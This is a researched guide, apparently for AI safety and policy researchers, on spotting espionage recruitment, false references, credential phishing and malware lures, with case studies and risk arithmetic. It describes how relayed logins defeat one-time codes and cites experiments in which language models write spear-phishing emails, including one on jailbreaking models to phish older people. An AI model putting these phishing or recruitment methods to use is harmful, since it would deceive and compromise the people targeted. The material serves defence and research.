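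A fee also makes an intrusive question look like a commission. A former diplomat would wonder why a stranger wanted a private view of US priorities in Venezuela, but consultancies routinely buy "assessments". Defense One describes such an offer, made in late 2025 to a former senior State Department official by someone claiming to represent a sham consulting firm. Burkett writes in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that CIA officers seem more authoritative to a potential source if they appear able to hire consultants and reward them generously.

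Burkett also recommends starting with a small favour, because people feel bound to return one. An ordinary fee is a poor way to create that feeling, because the researcher has already delivered the report in exchange, but an advance works better. Chen told the aide in January that he wanted to pay "as soon as possible in the next few days". If the aide had accepted, he would have had to do some work for Chen or return the money.

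The sender could also threaten to show the record of a payment to the recruit's employer or the police. The published cases show little sign of this, although people who have given in to blackmail have good reason to keep quiet. Burkett warns that people coerced into spying "rarely make ideal agents", because they are resentful and do only as much as they must. He was writing for American officers, and other services may be more willing to use coercion. A gentler method is to obtain one minor non-public item, such as an internal telephone directory, and then rely on the person's wish to behave consistently to get more.

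Hiding a payment can harm a recruit more than the payment itself. According to the indictment, Schultz and his contact discussed passing off their transfers as payments for "car customization". A false label like that is hard to explain innocently later. A researcher who tells their employer about a fee from the start has much less to fear from exposure.

Schultz's case also shows most clearly how payment works as a reward. In July 2022 he received $200 for a draft on what Russia's war in Ukraine could teach the United States about defending Taiwan. Two days later he said he wanted a long-term partnership. Within a week of the payment, the contact asked for documents that were not open-source and said open-source material would earn less. By the end of the month, the contact was offering more for classified material. In August the contact set a price of about $1,000 for each document marked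 controlled but unclassified.

Money is a common motive among Americans caught spying. Burkett cites a Defense Department study in which 47% of those active in the 32 years after 1947 said they spied for money, as did 74% of those exposed in the 1980s. These figures do not show how often an offer of money succeeds, because they rely on the spies' own explanations and some of the spies had volunteered to spy.

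### Do small payments and small first steps change behaviour?

Court cases tend to involve people who said yes, so they are a poor guide to how well the method works in general. Psychologists have tested one part of it, the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. In the original experiment, published by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser in 1966, a caller asked Californian housewives a few questions about household soaps. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the products. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have generally found a much smaller average effect.

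Payment may further weaken the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, a paper about support for blood donation, notes that the effect has not appeared consistently. It also explains that the effect depends on people feeling free to refuse the first request and having no reason except goodwill to accept it. A fee gives them another reason, so someone who wrote a report for $300 can attribute the work to the money and need not feel any commitment to the client. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a recruiter can succeed by starting with an unpaid favour, such as comments on a draft, than by starting with a paid report.

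Honest people also follow small requests with larger ones, so growing requests are not by themselves a sign of deceit. *Enhancing field GP engagement in hospital-based studies* describes how medical researchers sent family doctors a short opinion questionnaire in the hope that they would then fill in a much longer form.

Research on doctors is closer to the case of a paid adviser, because doctors accept real money and then make real professional decisions. US doctors receive more than $2 billion a year in personal payments from drug and device makers, mostly as meals, travel and fees for speaking or consulting, according to the 2023 study *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*. Companies must report these payments, so researchers can compare them with what each doctor prescribes.

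*Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) compared payments with prescribing for 725,169 prescribers, using records from 2013. Nearly half had received something, and the median among doctors who had was only $138. Larger payments were associated with higher prescribing costs. But a comparison at a single point in time cannot show which came first, and companies have good reason to pay doctors who already prescribe their drugs heavily. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* (Sharma, Vadhariya and colleagues, 2018), which looked at selected expensive brand-name drugs, has the same problem.

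*Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume* (Zezza and Bachhuber, 2018) uses a stronger design that follows doctors over time. It matches doctors who began receiving opioid-related payments in 2014 or 2015 with unpaid doctors in the same state and specialty who had similar opioid spending at the start, then compares how prescribing changed in each group. Payments were associated with more opioid prescribing and with more expensive drugs. The matching largely answers the objection that the paid doctors were already heavy prescribers, but companies may still have picked doctors whose prescribing was about to grow. The study also cannot separate the effect of a free lunch from that of the sales talk that came with it.

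A 2026 systematic review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, covers eight studies of how prescribing varies with the size or frequency of payments. Larger or more frequent payments were associated with more prescribing, even when the sums were small, though according to the review, companies' choice of which doctors to pay could explain part of the pattern. According to the 2023 study of cancer drugs, several papers that use methods designed to isolate cause and effect strongly suggest that payments do change prescribing. A 2026 study, *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, found some evidence that even "balanced" payments are associated with different prescribing, so taking money from rival companies may not solve the problem.

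Modest payments therefore probably sway professional judgement, which matters when a safety researcher accepts a speaking fee from an AI company and later reviews its safety plan. The studies are much less informative about whether money makes people give up secrets, because an evaluator who hands over unpublished test results breaks a promise, unlike a doctor who switches from one approved drug to another.

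### Four reports for one client

Suppose that a consultancy commissions four reports from a researcher who tests AI models for hacking ability. The figures are invented.

| Report | Question | Fee | Hours of work | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What tests have people published? | $300 | 6 | $50 |
| 2 | Which of them do specialists trust? | $600 | 6 | $100 |
| 3 | How do testers and AI companies work together before a release? | $1,200 | 4 | $300 |
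| 4 | Which tests did the newest unreleased model fail? | $2,500 | 2 | $1,250 |

The first report contains nothing secret, and the researcher may feel underpaid at $50 an hour. The second calls for opinions, some of which the researcher picked up from colleagues who don't know anyone is paying for them. The researcher could answer the third question harmlessly in general terms, but the details the client would value most come from confidential arrangements. Answering the fourth would break a promise to the company that supplied the model.

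Each fee is about double the previous one, and the hourly rate for the third report is normal for an expert network. The rate looks strange only at the fourth report, which takes little time because the researcher already knows the answer. A researcher who judged the work by its pay might notice nothing until then, but could have stopped at the second or third report by looking closely at the questions.

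Real payments are less regular. Schultz's first five were $200, $1,768, $898, $3,015 and $3,500. They seem to have depended on how many documents he sent and how those documents were marked. In November 2022 the contact complained that a paper from a second soldier, whom Schultz had brought in, was "too simple". The next payment was $1,000, which may be a coincidence. The largest payment, about $5,500, came the following March.

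### Is a high fee a warning?

Officials often treat easy money as a warning sign. When the Justice Department announced the seizure of the 13 websites, Assistant Attorney General John Eisenberg urged "extreme caution" about "offers of easy income for vague 'consulting' work". OpenAI notes that honest recruiters usually offer pay within a reasonable market range. The House aide reported Chen's offer because it seemed too good to be true.

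Treating unusually high pay as a warning sign would not have helped with the $300 offer to ICIJ or the $200 that Schultz received for his first report. A patient recruiter has good reason to start low, because a small fee raises no suspicion and the first report is only a test. The rule also flags honest people, since some wealthy donors and corporate sponsors in AI safety can afford to pay well above academic rates.

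Suppose that 2 of every 100 paid offers are deceptive, and that 1 of those 2 and 10 of the 98 honest offers pay unusually well. A researcher who turned down every high-paying offer would avoid one deceptive offer, accept the other, and lose ten honest ones. These proportions are made up, but most high-paying offers are likely to be honest as long as honest offers greatly outnumber deceptive ones.

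Eisenberg's warning is more useful than a rule about high fees because it also covers vagueness. A generous fee for a review of published papers is less worrying than a small one for unspecified "insights". Another useful sign is how the payer reacts when the recipient's employer gets involved. Honest sponsors routinely accept such scrutiny. In February 2026, for example, MIT invited an aide on the House science committee to a seminar on AI, and the invitation appears in a public disclosure filing from the House Committee on Ethics (2026). Later that month, the aide on the China committee told Chen that an internal ethics decision prevented him from taking the work, and Chen wrote back within days to suggest an "alternative path".

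## References, mutual contacts and borrowed identities

A researcher who gets an unexpected offer often looks first at who else is involved. An email feels much safer if it names a respected professor, copies in officials or comes from someone the researcher has heard of. Verification by reference means judging an offer genuine because of the people the sender names, copies in or claims to work with. A referee here is any such person, including the supposed sender if the researcher already trusts that name.

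Verification by reference can fail in four ways:

- The sender invented the referee.
- The referee exists, but someone else is writing in their name.
- The referee is real and sincere, but someone deceived them first.
- The referee is real but never agreed to be named, and may know nothing about the offer.

Genuine and false references look much the same in an inbox. A researcher can tell them apart by contacting the referee through an independent channel, one found without the sender's help.

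| What is wrong | Reply through the sender's contact details | Reply through an independent channel |
|---|---|---|
| Invented referee | Silence, or an answer from the sender | The named organisation has never heard of the person |
| Impersonated referee | An answer from the impostor | The real person denies writing |
| Deceived referee | A sincere recommendation | The same sincere recommendation |
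| Referee who never agreed | Silence, or an answer from the sender | The person says they are not involved |

### Invented officials on the copy line

On 22 May 2025 Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military at the London think tank Chatham House, received an email from a "Claudie S. Weber", who claimed to work for the US State Department. The email invited him to a consultation, as officials often did. It came from a Gmail address but was copied to four @state.gov addresses, one of them in Weber's name. In *Same Sea, New Phish*, an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025) found no evidence that Weber exists. They think the attacker probably made up the other officials too.

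The four State Department addresses on the copy line took almost no effort to invent. The department's mail server apparently accepts messages to any address, including ones that do not exist, and returns no error notice, so Giles could reply to everyone and see nothing wrong. Scott-Railton and colleagues suggest that a target in his position might expect one of the officials to speak up if the exchange were false. But nobody was receiving the messages, and real officials who were busy and saw no problem would also have stayed silent. A message sent from one of the four addresses would have been far better evidence, because sending mail from an address is much harder than copying it in.

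Weber then asked Giles to register for a State Department platform and sent a PDF with official-looking markings and a revision history. The instructions had him create an app-specific password, a code meant for older email programs that lets anyone who has it into an account without the usual second login step. After Giles had trouble with some of his accounts, Weber wrote that she had consulted "our IT Team", another group of colleagues he could not see, and that it wanted screenshots from both his work and personal accounts.

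Satter and Pearson report for Reuters that hackers and spies had targeted Giles before and that he is usually wary of unsolicited pitches. They put his mistake down to Weber's patience over nearly two weeks, the professional documents and the officials who seemed to be copied in, so the false referees were only part of the reason. He sent passwords for several accounts before Google noticed the attack and locked them. Google attributes the attack to a Russian state-backed group, which it links with only low confidence to hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service.

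Giles does not work on AI, but the case is closely relevant to AI policy analysts, who also get invitations to consult with officials.

### Real names, false senders

Attackers often find it easier to use a real person's reputation than to invent one. In the direct example from AI policy, the group TA419 used a senior Anthropic employee's name in emails. The most detailed accounts of this tactic come from other fields.

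In May 2025 Kuochun Hung, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese media outlet Watchout, received an interview request from someone claiming to be Yi-Shan Chen and to work for ICIJ. The real Chen edits a well-known Taiwanese magazine and belongs to ICIJ's network of journalists, but is not an employee. A quick search would have shown Hung that Chen existed and had worked with ICIJ on investigations, but not whether she had written the email.

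Hung was suspicious because the questions were too basic for a senior journalist, Chen's name was written in English rather than Chinese, and the address did not belong to ICIJ. When he continued the conversation on a messaging app, the impostor promised that an American ICIJ reporter would come to Taipei to interview him and sent a link to that reporter's page on a counterfeit ICIJ site. The impostor was in effect using one false reference to vouch for another. Hung did not click on the next link, which supposedly led to a list of questions. Months later the impostor offered to send him a new Samsung phone, which never arrived. According to ICIJ, the false Chen contacted at least five people in Taiwan, including a city councillor and a legislative assistant.

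*Tall Tales*, Citizen Lab's report on the campaign (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026), notes that the group behind it often reused borrowed identities with several targets. Reusing an identity saves effort and can also make it more convincing. Two people who discover that "Chen" has written to both of them may conclude that the request is genuine, even though the same impostor wrote to both.

Brown and colleagues are highly confident that the attacks were carried out at the Chinese government's request. They base this on the choice of targets, technical traces and earlier reports about the same web infrastructure. They could not identify the agency responsible, and suspect that private contractors did the work. The Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ that China opposes all cyberattacks.

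A second group in the same report took its cover story from the news. In June 2025 an ICIJ reporter received an email from "Bai Bin", supposedly a former judicial assistant in Beijing, offering documents about a $10 million embezzlement scheme. Chinese media had reported that a court employee of that name stole more than $4 million and fled the country. The sender said this accusation was part of the cover-up, so any news report the reporter found would have seemed to support the story. But the attacker carelessly used an email account in the name of a former US diplomat, and ICIJ concluded that the whistleblower was a fake who wanted the reporter's login details.

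Colleagues are easier to impersonate convincingly if the sender knows what they work on. Song Wu, the Chinese aerospace engineer mentioned earlier for his emails to NASA and university staff, allegedly wrote in the names of real American researchers, from addresses that sometimes differed from theirs by only a character or two. According to UT Austin, he and his associates learned enough about each target's work to make requests for particular software seem natural. Some of that software was export-controlled and had military uses. A phone call to the supposed colleague would have exposed any of the emails. US prosecutors charged Song in September 2024.

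Language models now make it easy to keep up such a correspondence. On 6 October 2026 the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack received a warm email about one of his books from "David Epstein", the name of a best-selling nonfiction author. *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026) describes how he answered in earnest at first, in case the email was real. The replies soon sounded machine-written, so he asked the AI model Claude for an opinion. Claude pointed out that the first message opened with "Hi Poldrack" and read like the book's back cover, that every reply had the same structure, and that the replies contained nothing only Epstein could have written, though it said none of this was proof.

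Epstein's office confirmed that he had not written the emails and said that many other authors had received similar ones. Nobody has identified the sender, and for the first two days Poldrack could not tell what they wanted. Poldrack and Hung both noticed odd wording, but neither could be sure from that alone, and the emails to Giles were fluent throughout. As language models improve, writing style will probably become an even less reliable sign of who wrote an email.

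### Deceived referees, and people nobody asked

There seems to be no fully documented case of a referee who was deceived and then sincerely recommended the sender to a colleague. Such cases may be rare, or the referee and the colleague may never have discovered the deception.

The closest evidence is about stolen accounts. ICIJ quotes Citizen Lab's warning that attackers can use stolen login details "in future attacks against the target or their contacts". An attacker who has tricked someone out of their login details can write to that person's contacts from a genuine address, so checking the address would not reveal the deception. Phoning the account's owner would, because the owner would know nothing about the message.

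A sincere recommendation is harder to deal with. One US Army officer wrote for Dickson Yeo's firm without knowing that the work was for Chinese intelligence. If a colleague had asked him about the firm, he could honestly have said that he had done the work and been paid. Referral rewards like those in NimbusHub's drafts could encourage such recommendations. Korbein Schultz brought a second soldier into his arrangement, but he had been selling restricted documents for months by then, so he was not an innocent referee.

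The easiest method is to use a name without its owner's permission, as Yeo did with a well-known consulting firm. Another impostor in the ICIJ campaign told a Taiwanese foreign ministry official that "headquarters" had passed on his contact details. According to ICIJ, journalists rarely use that word. It also left the official with no specific person to ask.

### A colleague who is already involved

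A recruiter can use a similar trick by saying that an unnamed colleague has already joined. The recipient may assume that the colleague has checked the offer. Asking around to find out who it is can feel nosy, especially if the work is supposed to be confidential.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, appears to have tried this on academics. Stony Brook University's senate recorded a MITRE study in which faculty seem to have received test solicitations saying an unnamed colleague was already involved. MITRE has apparently not published how many people received them, what the messages asked for or how anyone responded. Its *Media & Publications* lists a 2024 talk called "Behavioral Study on Researcher Risk Recognition and Reporting in Academia", which may describe the same work. It also says the team keeps most of its research unpublished, partly to avoid giving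 adversaries an advantage.

It is unknown whether mentioning a colleague made the faculty more likely to reply. Even a high reply rate would not show that it did, unless MITRE also sent some faculty the same message without mentioning a colleague.

In 2020, MITRE psychologists sent three LinkedIn messages to each of 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. The messages came from a supposed recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and were based on ones that real adversaries had sent. Each went clearly further than the one before. The psychologists then invited both people who had reported the messages and people who had not to an hour-long interview with a 109-item questionnaire. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, no more than 39% reported the approach. Many of the rest may simply have ignored a stranger on LinkedIn, so the figure does not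 show how many were fooled. The published summary does not mention whether the recruiter named any referees.

A real campaign against MITRE's own staff got an even weaker response. Over 15 days in March 2022, 57 employees received the same email from someone claiming to represent a consulting company that "integrates the world's top talents". Massey (2023), a risk director at MITRE, calls it recruitment for a foreign talent programme, through which a government attracts researchers working abroad, and discusses it alongside Chinese programmes. At least 25 of the 57 were AI experts, so this is one of the closer parallels for AI safety researchers, although nothing suggests that they worked on safety.

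Only three of the 57, or 5%, reported the email. Others said that they had deleted it, ignored it or never seen it. These are reasonable things to do with junk mail, but they make it hard for anyone to notice that dozens of colleagues have had the same message. They would also protect a sender who claimed that a colleague was already involved, because that claim is only easy to disprove in a workplace where people mention odd offers to each other. MITRE ran an awareness campaign about the incident, and reports of suspicious emails rose by 39%. (The match with the 39% in the earlier experiment is a coincidence.)

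### How much a reference lowers the risk

The effect of a good reference can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose that of 2,000 offers, 100 (5%) are hostile and 1,900 are honest. A researcher checks each offer by contacting the referee through details the sender supplied. The reference checks out for 95% of the honest offers, since a few honest referees are on leave or have forgotten the sender, and for 80% of the hostile ones, because the sender can arrange the answer.

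| | Hostile offers | Honest offers | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| The sender's reference checks out | 80 | 1,805 | About 4.2% |
| An independent check passes | 5 | 1,805 | About 0.3% |

The risk after a reference checks out is (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95), or about 0.042. The researcher feels reassured but faces almost the same risk as before the check, which was 0.05. The independent check in the last row cuts the risk by a factor of about 18. Both checks pass 95% of honest offers, so all of the improvement comes from the independent check passing only 5% of hostile offers, compared with 80% for the reference.

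These results depend on the 80%, and nobody has measured the real figure. If it were 20%, a passed reference would lower the risk to about 1.1%. An estimate of 20% may be fair for a criminal who sends thousands of emails and will not bother to answer as a referee, but it is too optimistic for an attacker as patient as the one who spent nearly two weeks on Giles.

The remaining risk also depends on the starting risk. For an evaluator testing an unreleased model, perhaps 20% of unexpected paid offers are hostile. An offer that passes a reference check would then still have about a 17% chance of being hostile, compared with about 1.3% for one that passes an independent check.

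Deceived referees weaken even the independent check. If 10 of the 100 hostile offers came through sincere but mistaken referees, all 10 would pass, along with 5% of the other 90. The remaining risk would still be low, at about 0.8%, but that is nearly three times as high as before, and most of the hostile offers that got through would be ones a friend had recommended.

A failed check is weaker evidence of hostility than it may seem. Of the offers whose references do not check out, 20 are hostile and 95 are honest, so a researcher who rejected them all would mostly turn away honest people. When an independent check fails, the offer is as likely to be honest as hostile, with 95 of each. A failed check is therefore a good reason to stop and ask more questions, but not to accuse anyone.

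### Three referees who rely on one another

Several references are much stronger evidence than one if the referees made up their minds separately. Suppose each referee is perceptive enough to vouch for only 40% of hostile senders but 95% of honest ones. One such reference lowers the chance that a sender is hostile from 5% to about 2.2%. Three, each based on the referee's own knowledge, lower it to about 0.4%, because a hostile sender would get all three only 6.4% of the time.

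Suppose nobody has met the organiser of a workshop on AI evaluations. Researcher A joins the committee after the organiser mentions that B is interested. B joins after seeing A's name on the website, and C joins because A and B are both listed. A fourth researcher who checks with all three will hear sincere endorsements from people with good reputations, none of whom knows anything about the organiser. If A later has doubts, C might be the one to reassure A.

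If B and C always follow A, their endorsements leave the risk at 2.2%. If each of them checks the organiser one time in ten and otherwise follows A, the risk falls only to about 1.9%. Three such referees reduce the risk slightly more than one does, and far less than three who each checked.

Giles's case is more extreme. The person he needed to check had apparently typed all four State Department addresses, so none of the four referees was an independent source.

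### When an introduction is good evidence

People in a small field can fairly reply that they could not work without introductions, because jobs, grants and early drafts often reach them through someone they know. A researcher who treated every mention of a colleague as a trick would offend honest people and miss good work. Demanding references would also favour the well connected, since a student in a country with no AI safety groups may have nobody to name. It would not stop an intelligence service, which can always name someone.

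In a small field, the referee is usually easy to reach. But an outsider can also use staff pages, conference programmes and lists of co-authors to work out whose name will impress whom. Anyone can find a plausible mutual contact in a few minutes, so mentioning one is very weak evidence that an approach is genuine, though it does give the researcher someone to ask.

The situation is different when the mutual contact makes the introduction. If a colleague writes unprompted to say that a former student is looking for reviewers, the colleague has chosen to be involved and stands to lose some credibility if it goes badly. The remaining dangers are that someone has stolen the colleague's account or deceived the colleague. A short phone call to the colleague deals with the first and lets the researcher probe the second.

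What the referee knows matters as much as how the researcher reaches them. A referee could have said "Yes, I've heard of them" in every failure described above. It is more useful to ask how the two met, what they have worked on together, who paid for it, and whether the referee is relying on someone else's opinion. The last question would have exposed the circle in the workshop example at once. If a message arrives in the referee's name, the question to ask is whether the referee sent it. The real Yi-Shan Chen could have confirmed her links to ICIJ without exposing the impostor, but she would have denied writing to Hung.

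Even a well-informed referee can only vouch for what they have seen. A former co-author can confirm that a consultant is a real person who does careful work, but probably doesn't know who the consultant's new client is. Such a reference may be enough for a public talk, but not for work that draws on privileged information.

Citizen Lab and UT Austin both recommend verifying a person's identity when they make certain requests, which is more practical than being suspicious of everyone. Scott-Railton and colleagues advise anyone who is asked to share account information or change a setting to confirm who is asking first, for example by phoning the requester's workplace. UT Austin recommends checking by phone, chat or in person before sending code, data or documents that a colleague has unexpectedly requested.

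Such a call also helps the person being impersonated. Chen reported her impostor to the Taiwanese authorities, and Epstein's office could tell Poldrack about the other authors only because some of them had contacted the office.

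## Invitations that lead to stolen accounts

An invitation to join an advisory committee can be the start of a recruitment or an attempt to steal the researcher's account. A recruiter needs the researcher's cooperation for months or years and usually pays for it, while an account thief may only need the researcher to log in on a fake page or open a malicious file once. The thief can then read the researcher's email without further help from the researcher.

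A researcher who would never sell a secret is therefore well protected against recruitment, but not against theft. The usual signs of recruitment may also be missing. A recruiter's questions become more intrusive with each report, but a thief may never ask about anything sensitive, because the answers are already in the researcher's mailbox. The first message often doesn't show whether the sender is a recruiter or a thief. One of the supposed consultancies that wrote to ICIJ reporters began like a recruiter and then sent a suspicious link.

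Credential phishing means tricking someone into entering a password or login code where an attacker can take it. The best-documented case involving AI policy is TA419's July 2026 campaign.

### The "AI Policy Advisory Committee"

From 8 July 2026, US experts on AI policy received emails in the name of Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office. Later emails used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that TA419, the group behind the emails, had been phishing staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Proofpoint was the first to describe the group publicly, in October 2026.

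Some of the July emails invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for help with a report on AI export controls and supply chains, supposedly for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. In February, the same group had emailed a think tank analyst while posing as a senior Anthropic employee. *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) gives that email's subject line as "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude", a topic people in AI policy were arguing about at the time.

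The first emails contained no malicious link, so a mail filter had little to catch. Only people who replied received a shortened link, which supposedly led to more information but opened a fake login page. By then they had shown interest and were probably expecting something to read. Waiting for a reply also meant that few people saw the fake page, so it was less likely that someone would report it.

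Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations and did not name them. Reuters identified one, Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a University of Pennsylvania centre on media, technology and democracy. He recounts in Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) that an email seemingly from Parker invited him to join a new AI policy project. It felt "slightly, nebulously off", so he checked with others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message.

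Engler was suspicious of the email but could not say exactly what was wrong with it. Asking around was enough to expose the impostor.

Reuters reports that Proofpoint attributed the campaign to a Chinese group based on the malware, the internet infrastructure behind the attacks, and a choice of targets that matches Chinese intelligence priorities. Shared tools and infrastructure are good evidence that the same people carried out several attacks. The choice of targets is weaker evidence of who they work for, since other governments would also like to know US plans for chip exports. Proofpoint calls the group only "China-aligned", so the phrase "Chinese spies" in Markovic's headline goes further than the published evidence. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

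Proofpoint thought the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". This fits the group's earlier focus on defence, energy and foreign policy, and its use of some web addresses that nearly copied those of real organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

According to Otto, Proofpoint did not say whether the group got into any accounts, so the campaign is direct evidence only that someone tried to break into the accounts of AI policy experts. The reported number of targets may be too low, because a security company mostly sees attacks on its own customers.

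### How the counterfeit login worked

The shortened link first led to a page with a fake loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Behind the screen, the page checked for automated visitors, which probably kept out some of the security programs that scan suspicious links. The target then saw what looked like a OneDrive folder of documents. Clicking on a document seemed to open a new Chrome window with a Microsoft login form.

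The attackers had drawn this window inside the web page. A drawn window can include an address bar that shows any address the attacker chooses, so even a careful person who checks it may be fooled. The page's real address is at the top of the browser window. A drawn window also can't be dragged beyond the edge of the page, as a real one can.

Older phishing pages simply stored whatever the victim typed. TA419's page passed it on to Microsoft while the target was still logging in, a method that security specialists call adversary-in-the-middle. In general terms, a relayed login goes like this:

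1. The target enters a password, and the counterfeit page forwards it to the real Microsoft service.
2. Microsoft accepts the password and asks for a one-time code, and the counterfeit page asks the target for the same code.
3. The target enters the code, and the page forwards it within seconds.
4. Microsoft accepts the login and sends back a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. The attacker keeps it.

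With the cookie, the attacker can open the account without logging in. Changing the password may not be enough to shut them out, so the victim or an administrator should also end every open session.

A one-time code fails here because it shows only that the person logging in has the right phone or app, not that they typed the code into the real website. Codes usually expire within a minute or so, which stops a thief from saving them for later, but a relay submits each code immediately. TA419 had automated this step, and Mascellino reports that its software also ticked "Keep me signed in" to make the stolen session last longer. Approving a login on a phone has the same weakness, because the target believes they are approving their own login.

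### Why passkeys resist it

Proofpoint advised organisations to adopt phishing-resistant logins such as passkeys. A passkey is tied to the genuine website, so it does not work on a counterfeit one. When someone creates a passkey, their device or password manager makes two linked keys, a public key that goes to the website and a private key that stays with the user. At each login, the website sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

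The browser also records which website each passkey belongs to. The drawn window on TA419's page could show a Microsoft address, but the browser would not offer the Microsoft passkey because the page came from a different site. The signed reply also includes the address of the page that requested it, so Microsoft could detect and refuse a signature that came from the wrong page. Neither check depends on the user noticing anything, which is their main advantage over advice to look carefully.

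Passkeys don't stop every attack. Many accounts still accept a password and code as a fallback, which attackers can collect on a counterfeit page. Attackers can also bypass the normal login. Keir Giles gave his attacker app-specific passwords, which work without it, so a passkey would not have protected him. A passkey is also little help once malware is on the researcher's computer, because the malware can copy the session cookie after a legitimate login.

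### Attachments and coding tasks

The two best-known attempts against people connected with AI companies, both in 2024, relied on malware. One was the email, mentioned earlier, to fewer than ten people tied to a leading US AI organisation. The sender used a free email account, claimed to have run into problems with an AI tool, and asked the recipient to pass some questions to technical staff. Opening the attachment could install SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0st RAT, which Chinese-speaking hackers have used for years. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, which would make their aim closer to technology theft than TA419's seems to have been.

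In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group it called SweetSpecter, and suspected was based in China, had emailed the SugarGh0st malware to OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with errors and attached a file that supposedly described them. OpenAI said its filters stopped the emails to work addresses, but the group also wrote to employees' personal addresses, which an employer's filters don't cover. Proofpoint had used almost the same name for the group behind the earlier emails but had not identified the organization they targeted, so the two companies may have been describing the same campaign.

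These attackers sent the file in the first email, whereas TA419 waited for a reply. A filter can examine an attachment from a stranger before anyone sees it, but a polite question about AI policy gives the filter much less to examine.

A job interview gives an attacker a plausible reason to ask a programmer to run unfamiliar code. In 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign it called Contagious Interview. The attackers posed as employers, invited software developers to interviews and had them download and run code containing hidden malware that could steal passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that a North Korean state-backed group was responsible. In a later variation, an interview website shows candidates a camera error and instructions to paste a supposed fix into their computer's command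 line.

The North Korean hackers who targeted security researchers in 2021 used a similar trick without a job offer. Google reported that they got to know a researcher, proposed working together on a software flaw, and then sent a programming project. A hidden file in the project ran when the researcher built the program.

No public case of a malicious interview task seems to involve an AI safety researcher, and the attackers in Contagious Interview probably targeted software developers mainly for cryptocurrency. But the method would suit the field, because technical applicants expect work tests, and a request to fix a broken evaluation or reproduce a result would seem ordinary. The danger is also hard to spot by reading the task, because a small program may download dozens of packages that the applicant never opens. An applicant who uses a work laptop also exposes their current employer.

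### Experiments on AI-written phishing

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person or small group. Writing a convincing personal email used to take time and some knowledge of the target, but language models can now do much of the research and writing. The best-known test of this is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024).

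Researchers recruited 101 people for a phishing study through flyers and emails around universities. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, without mentioning phishing. Each participant gave an affiliation and a field of work, which an AI tool used to search the web and write a profile of them. For one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used these profiles to write emails containing a link. Of the three comparison groups, one received an ordinary scam email, one received an email written by human experts, and one received an AI-written email that a person could correct before it was sent.

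Of the people who received the ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for both the experts' emails and the fully automated ones, and 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked. An automated email cost about four cents. Researching a target and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes. The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants.

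These rates are very uncertain because each group had only about 25 members. In a group that size, a 54% click rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 71%. The comparison with human experts also favored the AI, because the experts wrote a single email about interdisciplinary research for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, reports the same click rates for the same number of people, so it describes the same experiment.

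A much larger test suggests lower click rates and a clear advantage for human writers. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) included 7,741 people at a university. Given only an email address, the study's software searched the web, wrote a short profile and produced an email for about three cents. Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 3.9%, compared with 10.0% for AI-personalised emails and 24.2% for emails that a person had tailored to the recipient.

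*AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, argues that the true effect is probably larger. Participants knew about the study in advance and had received security training, and the researchers used only simple models that ran on their own computers. Stronger models would probably write better emails. But the warning and training may have reduced clicks on generic emails as much as on personalised ones, so it is less clear that personalisation would make a bigger difference among people who had neither.

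In a third experiment, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked a link. The emails used templates instead of individual research, and the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about email.

| Experiment | Participants | Type of email | People who clicked |
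|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people around universities | Ordinary scam | 12% |
| | | One email by human experts | 54% |
| | | Personalised by AI | 54% |
| | | Personalised by AI, checked by a person | 56% |
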